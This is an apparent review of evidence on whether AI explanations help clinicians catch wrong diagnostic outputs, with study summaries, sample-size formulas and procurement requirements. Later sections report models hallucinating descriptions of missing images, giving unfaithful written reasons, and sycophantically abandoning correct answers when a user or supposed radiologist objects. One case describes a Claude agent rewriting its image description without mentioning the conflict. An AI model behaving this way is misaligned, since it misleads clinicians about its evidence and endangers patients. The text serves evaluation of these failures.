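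These heatmaps should have made errors unusually easy to spot. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says the heatmaps explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who noticed that the heatmap highlighted bone had good reason to doubt a diagnosis of pneumonia. The participants weren't radiologists, who might have noticed this more often.

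An online experiment in 2022 compared two kinds of explanation among 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from a supposed AI. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. Some physicians saw a box around the area behind the advice, and the others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis. When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with typical X-rays. When it was wrong, they were correct 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with typical X-rays, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

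Physicians who saw boxes also tended to agree with the advice more quickly, whether or not it was right, so they were faster partly because they checked less.

Two of the eight X-rays showed a pneumothorax. Physicians diagnosed it correctly in 297 of 313 readings (95%) when the AI identified it, but in only 26 of 115 (23%) when the AI suggested pneumonia instead. Every group received an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind of explanation was better than none.

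Physicians in the same experiment also saw a confidence level, chosen at random between 65% and 94%. When the advice was right, boxes helped radiologists more than typical X-rays did only if the displayed confidence was low, and helped the other physicians only if it was high. A confidence score can therefore change how much an explanation helps, and the effect can vary between groups of readers. But these scores were unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the experiment couldn't test whether a calibrated score helps clinicians catch errors. Testing that would require randomly assigning clinicians to see a calibrated score or no score.

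More accurate explanations don't necessarily help clinicians catch wrong outputs. Software that mistakes a skin fold for a collapsed lung, for example, might still correctly describe the line it found. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), which compared written and visual explanations, found that correct explanations of wrong outputs misled people into agreeing with the AI. Incorrect explanations of right outputs also made people perform worse. Explanations helped when they and the output were both right or both wrong. A manufacturer that improves its explanations could therefore increase over-reliance, unless the explanations look worse when the output is wrong.

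Adding a saliency map to an AI prediction may do little to improve even clinicians' average accuracy. In one experiment, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a saliency map, but the last increase wasn't significant. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, rated only eight studies (15.7%) at low risk of bias, including this one.

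### Favorable results

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) found the clearest benefit of a visual explanation in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. They gave 222 physicians diagnostic advice on chest X-rays, with or without a mark showing where the finding was. With the mark, accuracy rose by 5.66% among internal medicine and emergency physicians, who then performed about as well as radiologists. Radiologists' own accuracy rose by 3.41%, which wasn't statistically significant, though the mark seemed to help them considerably on one especially difficult X-ray.

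All the advice was right, so physicians who followed every mark without thinking would have scored perfectly, and the experiment couldn't measure over-reliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges the same limitation. Such studies measure whether an explanation reduces under-reliance, which matters because a doctor who ignores a right flag may miss a collapsed lung, but they provide no evidence about contesting wrong flags.

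*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* describes software that distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles. It explains its diagnoses by naming features dermatologists already look for, such as grey patterns, and outlining them on the image. In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed lesions first without AI, then with the AI's diagnosis, then with its explanation as well. Adding the explanation increased their confidence and trust but not their accuracy.

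Clinicians' trust in the software rose more when its reasons overlapped with theirs. But a clinician and a model can make the same mistake, and their agreement would then make it harder to correct.

A later experiment did find a gain in accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) showed 76 dermatologists 16 lesions each. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% when an explanation was added. Of the dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. This version displayed only the software's highest-confidence explanation, which may have made the explanations easier to use.

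The dermatologists saw the same images in both phases, always with the explanation second, so a second look may account for some of the gain. Chanda and colleagues think this is unlikely because physicians are poor at recognizing medical images they have seen before, but random assignment would have settled the question.

In their eye-tracking data, Chanda and colleagues found that dermatologists looked more closely when they disagreed with the AI, with or without explanations. In the phase with the AI's diagnosis alone, dermatologists' eyes settled on an average of 14.2 points when they agreed with it and 19.6 when they disagreed. In the phase with explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. But when the AI was wrong, the researchers found no significant difference between the phases.

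*Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study of software that estimates heart attack risk, run by an expert group that Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency convened. Eight clinicians assessed ten synthetic patients. They made their own diagnoses, then saw the AI's answer, its confidence and a LIME chart of the factors behind that answer. The AI was wrong about two of the patients.

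The clinicians initially disagreed with the AI about six patients and switched to its answer for five. Accuracy rose, mainly because switching corrected their overestimates of risk for several low-risk patients. But they also accepted the AI's wrong conclusion that one high-risk patient was at low risk. They appear to have accepted one of the two wrong outputs, though two is far too few to estimate a rate.

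All eight clinicians said the explanations increased their confidence in their diagnoses. Because they saw the answer, the confidence score and the chart together, the pilot can't show which of these changed their minds. In the group's earlier workshops, the model had been 97% confident in both a right prediction and a wrong one, so the score wouldn't have helped clinicians tell them apart.

The same problem affects *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, a 2026 study in which 20 physicians predicted whether patients' lung cancer would be controlled. Seeing a prediction with a SHAP chart raised their sensitivity from 0.72 to 0.87 and their accuracy from 0.57 to 0.65, while specificity fell slightly. The physicians never saw the prediction without the chart, so the chart may have contributed nothing to these changes.

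### Explanations written by a language model

A language model can explain a diagnosis in ordinary sentences, which clinicians may find easier to check than a heatmap. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations on 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an older model.

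| Output | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Wrong diagnoses accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| List of five diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the top answer | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% for the top answer |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

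The ranges in the last column reflect whether the explanation itself was correct.

When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists in a study by Spitzer and colleagues accepted 30.4% of diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain output. The study's overall result is encouraging, but these figures don't provide good support for the researchers' conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

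The benefit of step-by-step reasoning probably came mostly from correct diagnoses. GPT-4 was correct slightly more often when it wrote out its reasoning, although step-by-step reasoning kept an advantage after the researchers adjusted for this. They found no significant effect when they compared only cases where GPT-4 was correct in every format or wrong in every format.

The list of five did worst, even though doctors are taught to consider alternatives to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Perhaps a ranked list makes the top answer look as if someone has already weighed it against the others. GPT-4 also got different cases wrong depending on the format, so the list's wrong answers may have been more plausible.

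### Why the results conflict

The findings conflict much less when right and wrong outputs are considered separately. The best evidence that explanations help, from Gaube and colleagues, concerns correct advice. Explanations helped much less when the advice was wrong. Jabbour and colleagues found a small, uncertain benefit from heatmaps when the model was biased. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with the plain output, and much more often with the list of five.

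How much an explanation helps also depends on the task. A mark on a rib fracture lets a doctor verify the finding, as Fok and Weld would predict. A heatmap over the lungs helps her less in deciding between pneumonia and heart failure, because both can affect the same area.

Both right and wrong outputs affect less experienced clinicians more. Software that marked the correct location helped emergency physicians match radiologists, but when it marked a false aneurysm, it misled inexperienced readers most. A hospital that buys software to support its least experienced staff should therefore be especially concerned that they will rely on it too much.

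Clinicians with similar experience can also respond very differently. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and an obstetric trainee to estimate fetal age from 65 ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days without the model, 15.7 days with its estimate, and 14.3 days when they also saw an explanation based on similar training images and heatmaps. The improvement from adding the explanation wasn't significant.

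Because these outputs are numbers, Nicolson and colleagues defined over-reliance as relying on the model when its estimate was worse than the clinician's own, and under-reliance as not relying on it when its estimate was better. Reliance was appropriate in 65.8% of estimates without explanations and 69.2% with them, which wasn't a significant change either.

Some participants changed much more than the averages suggest. With explanations, one participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some participants became less accurate. The researchers checked whether characteristics such as age and clinical experience predicted who would benefit, but found no predictor that they could have known beforehand.

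Participants who later said the explanations had helped them tended to improve. But this result comes from only ten people, and Nicolson and colleagues note that earlier research found no such link. A hospital shouldn't rely on a satisfaction survey to judge whether explanations help its clinicians catch errors.

### How many clinicians a test needs

Suppose clinicians accept 40% of wrong outputs without a heatmap, and a buyer wants to know whether a heatmap reduces this to 25%. The usual standards are a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none and an 80% chance, called power, of detecting a real one. The number of decisions about wrong outputs that each arm, or group, needs is:

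n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.40, p₂ is 0.25, and p is their average, 0.325. The two terms in the brackets come to about 1.30 and 0.55. The square of their sum is about 3.41, and dividing by 0.15² gives 152 decisions.

That would be enough if each decision came from a different clinician. In practice, each clinician makes many, and some clinicians accept almost everything while others are skeptical. Twenty decisions from one person therefore provide less information than one decision each from 20 people. The correction is:

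corrected n = n × (1 + (m − 1) × r)

In this formula, m is the number of wrong outputs each clinician sees and r is the correlation between decisions by the same clinician. If m is 20 and r is 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9. Each arm then needs 441 decisions, or 23 clinicians. Comparing two arms takes 46 clinicians, and studying all four takes 92.

The correlation is partly a guess. Gaube and colleagues' statistical model implies a correlation of about 0.12, but only for correct advice. The wide differences Nicolson and colleagues found suggest it could be higher.

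| Wrong outputs per clinician | Correlation | Decisions per arm | Clinicians per arm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.10 | 441 | 23 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 499 | 25 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 1,019 | 51 |
| 40 | 0.10 | 745 | 19 |

Doubling the number of wrong outputs each clinician sees reduces the number of clinicians needed per arm by only four, so recruiting more clinicians is usually better than giving each one more cases. Small effects take many more decisions to detect. A fall from 40% to 35%, for example, would require about 1,471 decisions per arm before the correction.

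If the groups in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment were equal in size, about 25 radiologists were given step-by-step reasoning and about 25 the plain output, and each radiologist saw four or five wrong diagnoses. That gives only 100 to 125 decisions about wrong outputs per group, too few to reliably detect even a fall from 40% to 25%. The MHRA pilot had 16 such decisions in total.

### From the laboratory to the hospital

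Laboratory studies use a high proportion of wrong outputs because researchers would otherwise need far more cases. If 4% of outputs were wrong, a clinician would have to read 500 cases to see 20 errors. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the outputs in their main set wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes the experiment itself as strong but warns against applying its figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated.

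Studies also often include far more disease than clinicians normally see. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) examined this issue using equal numbers of women with and without cancer, whereas the great majority of women screened don't have it. Radiologists who expect to find cancer in half the images may treat both the images and the AI's output differently.

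It is hard to say whether clinicians over-rely on AI more or less in practice than in experiments. Participants in an experiment may take less care because their mistakes harm no patient, but they may also be more suspicious because they expect the researchers to trick them. At work, clinicians have less time, but they can ask a colleague or order another scan, and over months they may learn where the software fails.

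Benefits seen in small or unusual settings can shrink in larger trials. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, describe a trial at one hospital in which AI reduced the share of stomach tumors that doctors missed from 27.3% to 6.1%. A later trial with 29,514 participants at 24 hospitals found no significant improvement in detection. Neither result concerns explanations, but a heatmap that helps in a small reader study could also prove less helpful in a larger trial.

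The error rate also depends on which outputs a clinician is reviewing. In Qure.ai's test of its pneumothorax software, about 4% of all outputs were wrong. At a hospital where 2% of X-rays show the condition, about 65% of the software's flags would be wrong, but only about one in 860 of its negative results would be. A radiologist there would get regular practice at rejecting false flags but almost none at catching missed cases. Long experience would also give her good reason to trust a negative result.

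## Choosing explanations other than heatmaps and scores

The radiologist in the pneumothorax case can check a written finding such as "visible pleural line, 2 cm from the chest wall." A pleural line is the thin edge of a collapsed lung, so she can look for it, measure the distance, and say so if the software is wrong. She can't dispute a colored patch over the upper right chest, because it contains no claim that could be false. The table shows what she might see with five alternatives to a heatmap, and which of the clinician's five questions each could help answer.

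| Explanation | What the radiologist might see | Questions it helps answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named findings | "Absent lung markings: yes" | What evidence did it use? What would change the output? |
| Measurement | "Visible pleural line, 2 cm from the chest wall" | What evidence did it use? |
| Similar cases | Five earlier X-rays: three pneumothoraces and two skin folds | How often is it wrong on such patients? (Very roughly) |
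| Counterfactual | Her X-ray with the line faded out and a score of 0.45 | What would change the output? |
| Written reason | "A pleural line is visible, with no lung markings beyond it" | What evidence did it use? (If the reason is faithful) |

None of these explanations shows whether the patient is within the system's scope or how confident the system is, so the clinician would still need the manufacturer's documentation and a calibrated score.

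### Named findings

In a concept model, a neural network estimates whether each finding on a fixed list is present, and a simpler calculation turns those estimates into a diagnosis. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026) describes one with 11 findings. A radiologist specified which diseases cause which findings, and the model works backward from findings to disease. Its main evidence for pneumothorax is absent lung markings, meaning that the fine vessels normally visible in the lung don't reach the chest wall.

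A simplified version shows how a correction works. Suppose this is the only finding that matters, and it appears on 80% of X-rays with a pneumothorax and 5% of those without. At a hospital where 20% of patients have the condition, the starting odds are 0.25:

- If markings are absent, the odds are 0.25 × (0.80/0.05) = 4, a probability of 0.80.
- If markings are present, the odds are 0.25 × (0.20/0.95) = 0.053, a probability of 0.05.

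If the radiologist sees markings all the way to the chest wall, she corrects the finding and the score falls from 0.80 to 0.05. A colleague can check her reason on the same image.

Naming findings didn't reduce accuracy here. The average AUROC was 0.797, against 0.683 for a network of the same design that went straight from image to diagnosis. But the AUROC for absent lung markings was only 0.765, so the radiologist would often have to correct that finding. Without the radiologist's constraints, a version that learned its own links connected pneumothorax to an "unremarkable" X-ray. Rafferty and colleagues haven't yet tested the explanations with clinicians.

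Concept models can also fail through "leakage". *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains that the estimate for a finding can carry information beyond that finding, which makes the model behave erratically when someone corrects the estimate. For example, a high estimate for absent lung markings might partly reflect a chest drain.

Developers have tried to train models so that doctors' corrections do less harm. *When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested this on breast ultrasound, where a doctor can correct the model's findings, such as the margin of a lump. One training method reduced the harm from corrections but reduced their benefit even more, in all 21 comparisons. Corrections do little harm when a model barely responds to them, so a buyer should ask how much they improve the diagnosis as well as how often they make it worse.

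A scoring system is simpler. A hypothetical one might give three points for a pleural line and two for absent lung markings beyond it, and flag the X-ray at four. If both are present, the radiologist can see that without the line the total would fall from five to two and the X-ray would not be flagged. Rudin recommends this kind of model, but it leaves out any finding that isn't on its list.

### Measurements the clinician can repeat

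*Improving Clinical Imaging Systems using Cognition based Approaches* (2025) found that clinicians favored outputs that followed their own methods, such as measuring the cardiothoracic ratio (the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest), because such outputs were easier to supervise.

Software can accurately measure the wrong structure. In the pneumothorax case, the radiologist might find that the line is 2 cm from the chest wall, as reported, but that lung markings continue beyond it, which suggests a skin fold. Because the software identified the line it measured, she can check that line and reject the flag.

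If a separate program measures the line after the model has flagged the X-ray, the measurement helps the clinician check this image but may have had nothing to do with why the model flagged it.

### Similar cases with known outcomes

A retrieval system searches an archive for images that resemble the patient's. *Mind the gap*, a review of such systems in radiology, warns that even the closest match can mislead unless the archive has a reliable diagnosis for it. For the pneumothorax flag, that diagnosis might come from a CT scan. If two of the five closest matches were confirmed skin folds, the radiologist would have a specific alternative to consider, although five cases are far too few to estimate an error rate.

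Results with clinicians are promising but uneven. In *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists*, trainees diagnosed 35.7% of lung disease cases correctly without the system and 53.6% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. That paper cites another study in which residents improved from 60.7% to 93.3%. In *Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment* (2025), the effect on four pathologists varied by task and reader, but confidence rose for every reader on both tasks, so it was a poor guide to whether the retrieved cases had helped.

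Similar cases explain the output only if the model used them to produce it. Prototype networks do, because they base the prediction on how closely parts of the image resemble stored examples. But the resemblance may not be medical. For example, a model could match two chest X-rays because both show a drain. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a radiologist judged only 20 of 30 matches clinically similar.

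### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual shows the smallest change that would reverse the output. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, make one for an X-ray in three steps:

1. A second network compresses the X-ray into a list of numbers from which it can rebuild the image.
2. The software adjusts those numbers in the direction that lowers the diagnostic model's score.
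3. It rebuilds the image after each adjustment, producing a short video in which the feature behind the prediction fades.

If the line fades in the pneumothorax case, the flag probably depended on it. If a chest drain fades instead, the radiologist has found that the model uses the drain as a shortcut.

Cohen and colleagues showed two radiologists 240 predictions, half of them wrong, with saliency maps and with these videos. The videos raised the radiologists' confidence in correct predictions by 0.15 on a five-point scale but didn't lower it in wrong ones. Still, one radiologist concluded from the videos that the model was using the chest tube to predict pneumothorax. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), a shorter account of the experiment, adds that when the model mistook an implanted port for a mass, the port shrank in the video.

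The main weakness is that the second network also shapes the picture. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a user can't easily tell whether a change reflects the diagnostic model or the image generator. The paper's method uses no generator. It takes an image the model classified as healthy and gradually adds pixel values from a similar image the model classified as diseased, until the classification changes. This could help with missed findings, where the clinician has no flag to examine, but the researchers haven't yet tested it with clinicians.

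### Written reasons

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and generates text. For the pneumothorax flag, it might write that a pleural line is visible in the upper right chest with no lung markings beyond it. The radiologist can check every part of that sentence, but a model can produce the same sentence without using the X-ray.

The model generates text piece by piece, choosing words that fit the image and the preceding text. Radiology reports often mention absent lung markings alongside pneumothorax, so the model may write that phrase because it is common in such reports, whatever the X-ray shows. If the model gives its answer first, the reason that follows can't have produced that answer. If the reason comes first, it might have produced the answer, but something else, such as the wording of the question, may already have made that answer likely.

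In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem by asking models questions about images without providing them. Leading models from late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. They also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. It never received an X-ray, yet it scored higher than the leading models and radiologists on the benchmark, and some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

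Training can reduce how often models give answers that the image doesn't support. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested models with blank or unrelated images. They gave unsupported answers in 45% to 88% of cases before training and 3% to 18% afterward. The trained models also refused to answer questions about some valid images. Most of the remaining failures involved a real image of the right kind but not the one in question, which in a hospital could be another patient's chest X-ray.

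### Testing whether a written reason is faithful

A stated reason is faithful only if it depends on the image and the model's answer depends on it. Researchers test these two conditions separately by altering the input or the stated reason and checking whether the answer changes accordingly.

One way to alter the input is to add a misleading cue. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) did this with non-medical images in *Beyond What They Say*. When they marked the wrong answer on 50 pictures of colored shapes, one model chose it 44 times and failed to mention the mark in 40 of those cases. When they also added a written hint for the same wrong answer, the model chose it even more often, 49 times, though it mentioned at least one of the cues in all but six. So if a model acknowledges a referral note that suggests pneumothorax, the radiologist shouldn't assume that it has resisted the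 suggestion.

In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Basu and colleagues (2026) altered the stated reason instead. They changed one clinical detail in a medical model's reasoning and made the model continue from the altered text as if the text were its own. In the pneumothorax case, they might change "no lung markings beyond the line" to "lung markings beyond the line". If the model still answered "pneumothorax", its answer wouldn't have depended on that detail.

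| Test | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer followed the altered detail | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| Answer followed when the detail was left or right | 17.2% | 47.4% |
| Answer changed after harmless rewording | 3.3% | 0.5% |

The stated reasoning therefore influenced most answers, but had much less influence over which side of the body the answer concerned. If an answer gives the wrong side for a collapsed lung, a doctor who trusts it could put a drain into the healthy lung. Both models are small, and larger ones may behave differently.

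Even a perfect score on this test wouldn't show that the reasoning came from the X-ray. The models usually followed the altered details, even though these contradicted their original readings. A buyer should ask for both kinds of test.

Asking a model for a reason can also make its answer less accurate. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that models often did worse on medical image questions when they reasoned step by step than when they answered directly. The paper suggests that an early mistake in reading the image carries through the later steps.

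If a hospital uses a second model to check the first one's reasons, persuasive reasons can mislead that model too. In *Med-StepBench* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 88% of false statements about medical images when it saw the statements alone, but 70% when a clinician's written rationale accompanied them. For now, the radiologist should treat a written reason as a list of things to look for on the X-ray, not as a record of how the model reached its answer.

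### Objecting to a system that replies

A radiologist using a conversational system can type "I think that line is a skin fold" and see whether the system withdraws the flag. The reply helps her only if the system is more likely to withdraw the flag when she is right than when she is wrong.

Suppose she objects to 100 flags, of which 60 are wrong.

| System | Wrong flags withdrawn | Right flags withdrawn | Withdrawn flags that were wrong | Kept flags that were wrong |
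| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always gives way | 60 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 60% | None kept |
| Never gives way | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 | None withdrawn | 60% |
| Gives way selectively | 45 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 85% | 32% |

With either of the first two systems, the chance that she is right is 60% both before and after the exchange. The system that always gives way may be more dangerous, because its agreement feels like a second opinion.

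Some medical models usually abandon a correct answer when a user disputes it. In *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), a scripted user disputed correct answers about scans, sometimes with a fabricated prescription. Four small open models abandoned 80.1% of 6,488 correct answers. In 915 conversations, a model's reply rejected the prescription and kept the correct answer, but in 40% of these the model later switched to the wrong one. The user never corrected a wrong answer, so the experiment doesn't show how well the models respond to valid objections.

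A model built for medicine isn't necessarily safer. MedGemma, the medical model in that experiment, gave up 99.6% of its correct answers. *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (2025) also found that highly specialized medical models were more susceptible to social cues than general ones.

Larger models can also defer to a false finding. In an August 2026 pilot audit, Roy and colleagues tested four Claude models as imaging agents, which are language models that can call other software. The models answered 20 yes-or-no questions from radiology images. The researchers then gave them a false finding, either through an image-analysis tool or as a sentence attributed to a radiologist.

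Claude Opus 5, the highest-tier model tested, abandoned a correct answer in 1 of 13 cases when the false finding came from the tool and in 10 of 13 when it was presented as the radiologist's statement. Claude Haiku 4.5, the lowest-tier model, abandoned correct answers more than 80% of the time in both conditions.

This doesn't prove that the agents deferred to the radiologist because of the radiologist's role. The tool returned structured data, and only when the agent called it, while the radiologist's statement arrived as ordinary text in the conversation. Either difference could explain the result. The audit was also small, with 20 questions instead of the planned 251. But a radiologist's typed objection would resemble the statement much more than the tool's data, so the result is a good reason to test any product that accepts objections.

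When the agents gave up a correct answer, their explanations almost never mentioned a conflict with the new finding. In one case, Opus 5 first described the diaphragm as normally domed. After the false statement, it reported that the dome was gone and that it agreed with the radiologist. Anyone who read only the second explanation would think the image supported it, so a hospital should keep both the original and revised outputs.

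### What users of an eye-scan prototype wanted

*Co-Annotator* (Li, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for diagnosing wet macular degeneration, an eye disease that can destroy central vision. The prototype uses one model to highlight areas of a retinal scan where specialists would probably look, and another to draft a list of findings that the doctor can edit.

Eight trainee eye doctors tested the two together. Their correct diagnoses per minute rose from 3.40 to 4.76, and the time they spent editing comments fell by two-thirds. Accuracy didn't change significantly. Practice may explain some of the extra speed, since everyone worked without help first.

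The trainees wanted to read the scan themselves before seeing any guidance, which they could do by switching off the highlighting. They also asked for a few precise marks instead of a broad overlay, with a reason for each mark. One said, "Just telling me where to look isn't enough." The researchers haven't yet built or tested the precise marks or the reasons.

Linking marks on an image to written reasons would need care. One trainee felt more confident when the text mentioned fluid and the heatmap highlighted a spot, but different models had produced the text and the heatmap, so the spot didn't show what the text was based on. Trainees also missed some errors when editing the drafts. In an earlier test, four trainees deleted "hemorrhage", a term outside the approved list, only 71% of the time it appeared.

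## Writing the requirement for each risk class

A specification for a diagnostic tool has to state what users must see, which tests the product must pass and what happens when someone disagrees with an output. The answers differ for these three devices:

- a tool that estimates a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke from routine medical records
- the pneumothorax flag, used for triage, with a radiologist reading every X-ray
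- a screener that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye's blood vessels that can cause blindness, and reports a result without a clinician reading the photographs.

In the table, L marks a legal requirement and P marks a proposal. The legal requirements on information and testing are American. In Europe, the AI Act's duties on interpreting and overriding outputs will cover all three devices from August 2028, unless the pending reform removes them.

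| | Heart risk estimate | Pneumothorax flag | Eye screener |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class in Europe | IIa or higher (L) | IIb under the official guidance (L) | Probably IIb (L) |
| Class in the US | None, while the FDA chooses not to regulate it (L) | II (L) | II (L) |
| Who can check the output | The doctor can check the inputs but not the percentage | The radiologist, on the X-ray | Nobody at the visit |
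| Information for the user | The basis of the estimate, including key variables and missing data (L, to stay unregulated). Inputs the doctor can correct (P) | No mark on the original image (L). The threshold, and how many of 100 local flags are right (P) | Warnings that this is only a screening result and that follow-up care is critical (L). The next step, and how to get a human reading (P) |
| Tests and levels | Observed events divided by predicted events: 0.8 to 1.25, from at least 100 events (P) | Evidence of effective triage (L). Sensitivity with a lower confidence limit of at least 90%, and at most 10 misses in 100 local cases (P) | Sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, in realistic conditions (L). Sensitivity of at least 85%, with a lower confidence limit of at least 80% (P) |
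| Poor or missing input | No estimate if a key value is missing (P) | A "not analyzed" notice, never a negative result (P) | Retake the photograph, then refer the patient (P) |
| Disagreement | The doctor corrects the inputs, reruns the tool and records any remaining doubt (P) | The radiologist rejects the flag in one step, and a second reader settles doubtful cases (P) | An eye specialist reads the photographs or examines the patient (P) |

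The screener's European class is an inference from the official guidance, which puts diagnostic software in class IIb if the patient's situation is serious. An authority that considered the risk of blindness critical would put the screener in class III. In the United States, the flag and the screener are both in Class II, so a specification based on class alone would set the same requirements for both, even though a radiologist reads every image the flag processes and nobody reads the screener's images.

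### Reasons for the levels

American law requires tests but mostly doesn't set a pass mark, so manufacturers' own goals vary. The summary for CXRDetectAI, a pneumothorax triage product the FDA cleared in July 2026, gives a goal of an AUROC above 0.95. For another product, EFAI PNXXR, the requirement was only that the lower confidence limits for sensitivity and specificity exceed 80%, according to a summary republished by Innolitics. The levels proposed here are also judgments, and a buyer who prefers others should write down why.

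For the heart risk estimate, a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 means that a displayed risk of 10% corresponds to a real risk of 8% to 12.5%. Most doctors would probably give similar advice across that range. The margin of error on the ratio is about 20% with 100 events and about 36% with 30. Waiting ten years for the result is impractical, so the hospital should run the tool on ten-year-old records and count the patients who later had a heart attack or stroke. If many patients started preventive drugs during those ten years, the tool will seem to overestimate risk.

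The pneumothorax flag needs a strict limit on misses because the radiologist can't contest a flag that never appears. A lower confidence limit of 90% on sensitivity is attainable, since CXRDetectAI detected 97.4% of 190 pneumothoraces, with a lower limit of 94.0%.

Before using the software, the hospital should also run it on 100 of its own archived X-rays that show a confirmed pneumothorax and no chest drain. If the software's true sensitivity were 94.5%, as in Qure.ai's test, it would have only about a 2% chance of missing more than ten. More than ten misses would therefore be a good reason to adjust the threshold or reject the product.

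A buyer who also wants a heatmap needs a detection product such as Chest-CAD. Chest-CAD's manufacturer tested it with 24 clinicians who each read 238 cases, according to another summary on Innolitics. With the software, their sensitivity rose from 75.7% to 85.6% and their specificity from 84.3% to 87.0%.

Those averages don't show how often the clinicians accepted a wrong mark. If a vendor claims that its map helps radiologists reject false flags, the buyer should ask for a study that shows a statistically significant fall in the share of false flags they accept and is large enough to detect a drop from 40% to 25%. Few vendors would pay for a study that could detect a much smaller drop.

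### A screener with no clinician to contest it

Primary care staff take the photographs for the eye screener, but they usually can't interpret retinal images, so a heatmap would give them nothing they could check. The safeguards have to be validation before the visit, and referral and review after it.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested a screener called IDx-DR on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Existing staff took the photographs after four hours of training. Specialist photographers then took better images, which an independent center graded. IDx-DR detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild retinopathy and cleared 90.7% of the others, exceeding the goals of 85% and 82.5%. Based on these results, the FDA authorized IDx-DR in 2018 as the first diagnostic AI in any field to work without a clinician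 interpreting the image.

The lower confidence limit for IDx-DR's sensitivity was 81.8%, so the trial doesn't rule out a true sensitivity below the goal. A limit of 80% is still reasonable, because earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite found that ophthalmologists examining the eye directly detected only 33% to 73% of such disease. A stricter limit could keep a useful test from patients, more than half of whom miss their recommended eye exams.

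A newer screener, AEYE-DS, had goals of 82% sensitivity and 87% specificity. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026), the manufacturer's paper, reports a sensitivity of 93% in the first study, with a lower limit of 83%. A second study, with a handheld camera, found a sensitivity of 92%, but the lower limit was 79%, so that result would narrowly fail the proposed requirement. A larger study could show whether it would fail only because the estimate was imprecise.

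The eCFR requires manufacturers of these screeners to test how results vary with the user and the camera, provide training in taking good photographs, and test whether the training works, but it sets no minimum sensitivity. The testing and training rules make sense because the operator has more influence over the photograph than over the diagnosis.

Screening software must also reject photographs it can't assess. In the AEYE-DS studies, staff could try three times to get a usable photograph, dilate the patient's pupils with eye drops, and try three more times. If all six attempts failed, the software gave no result.

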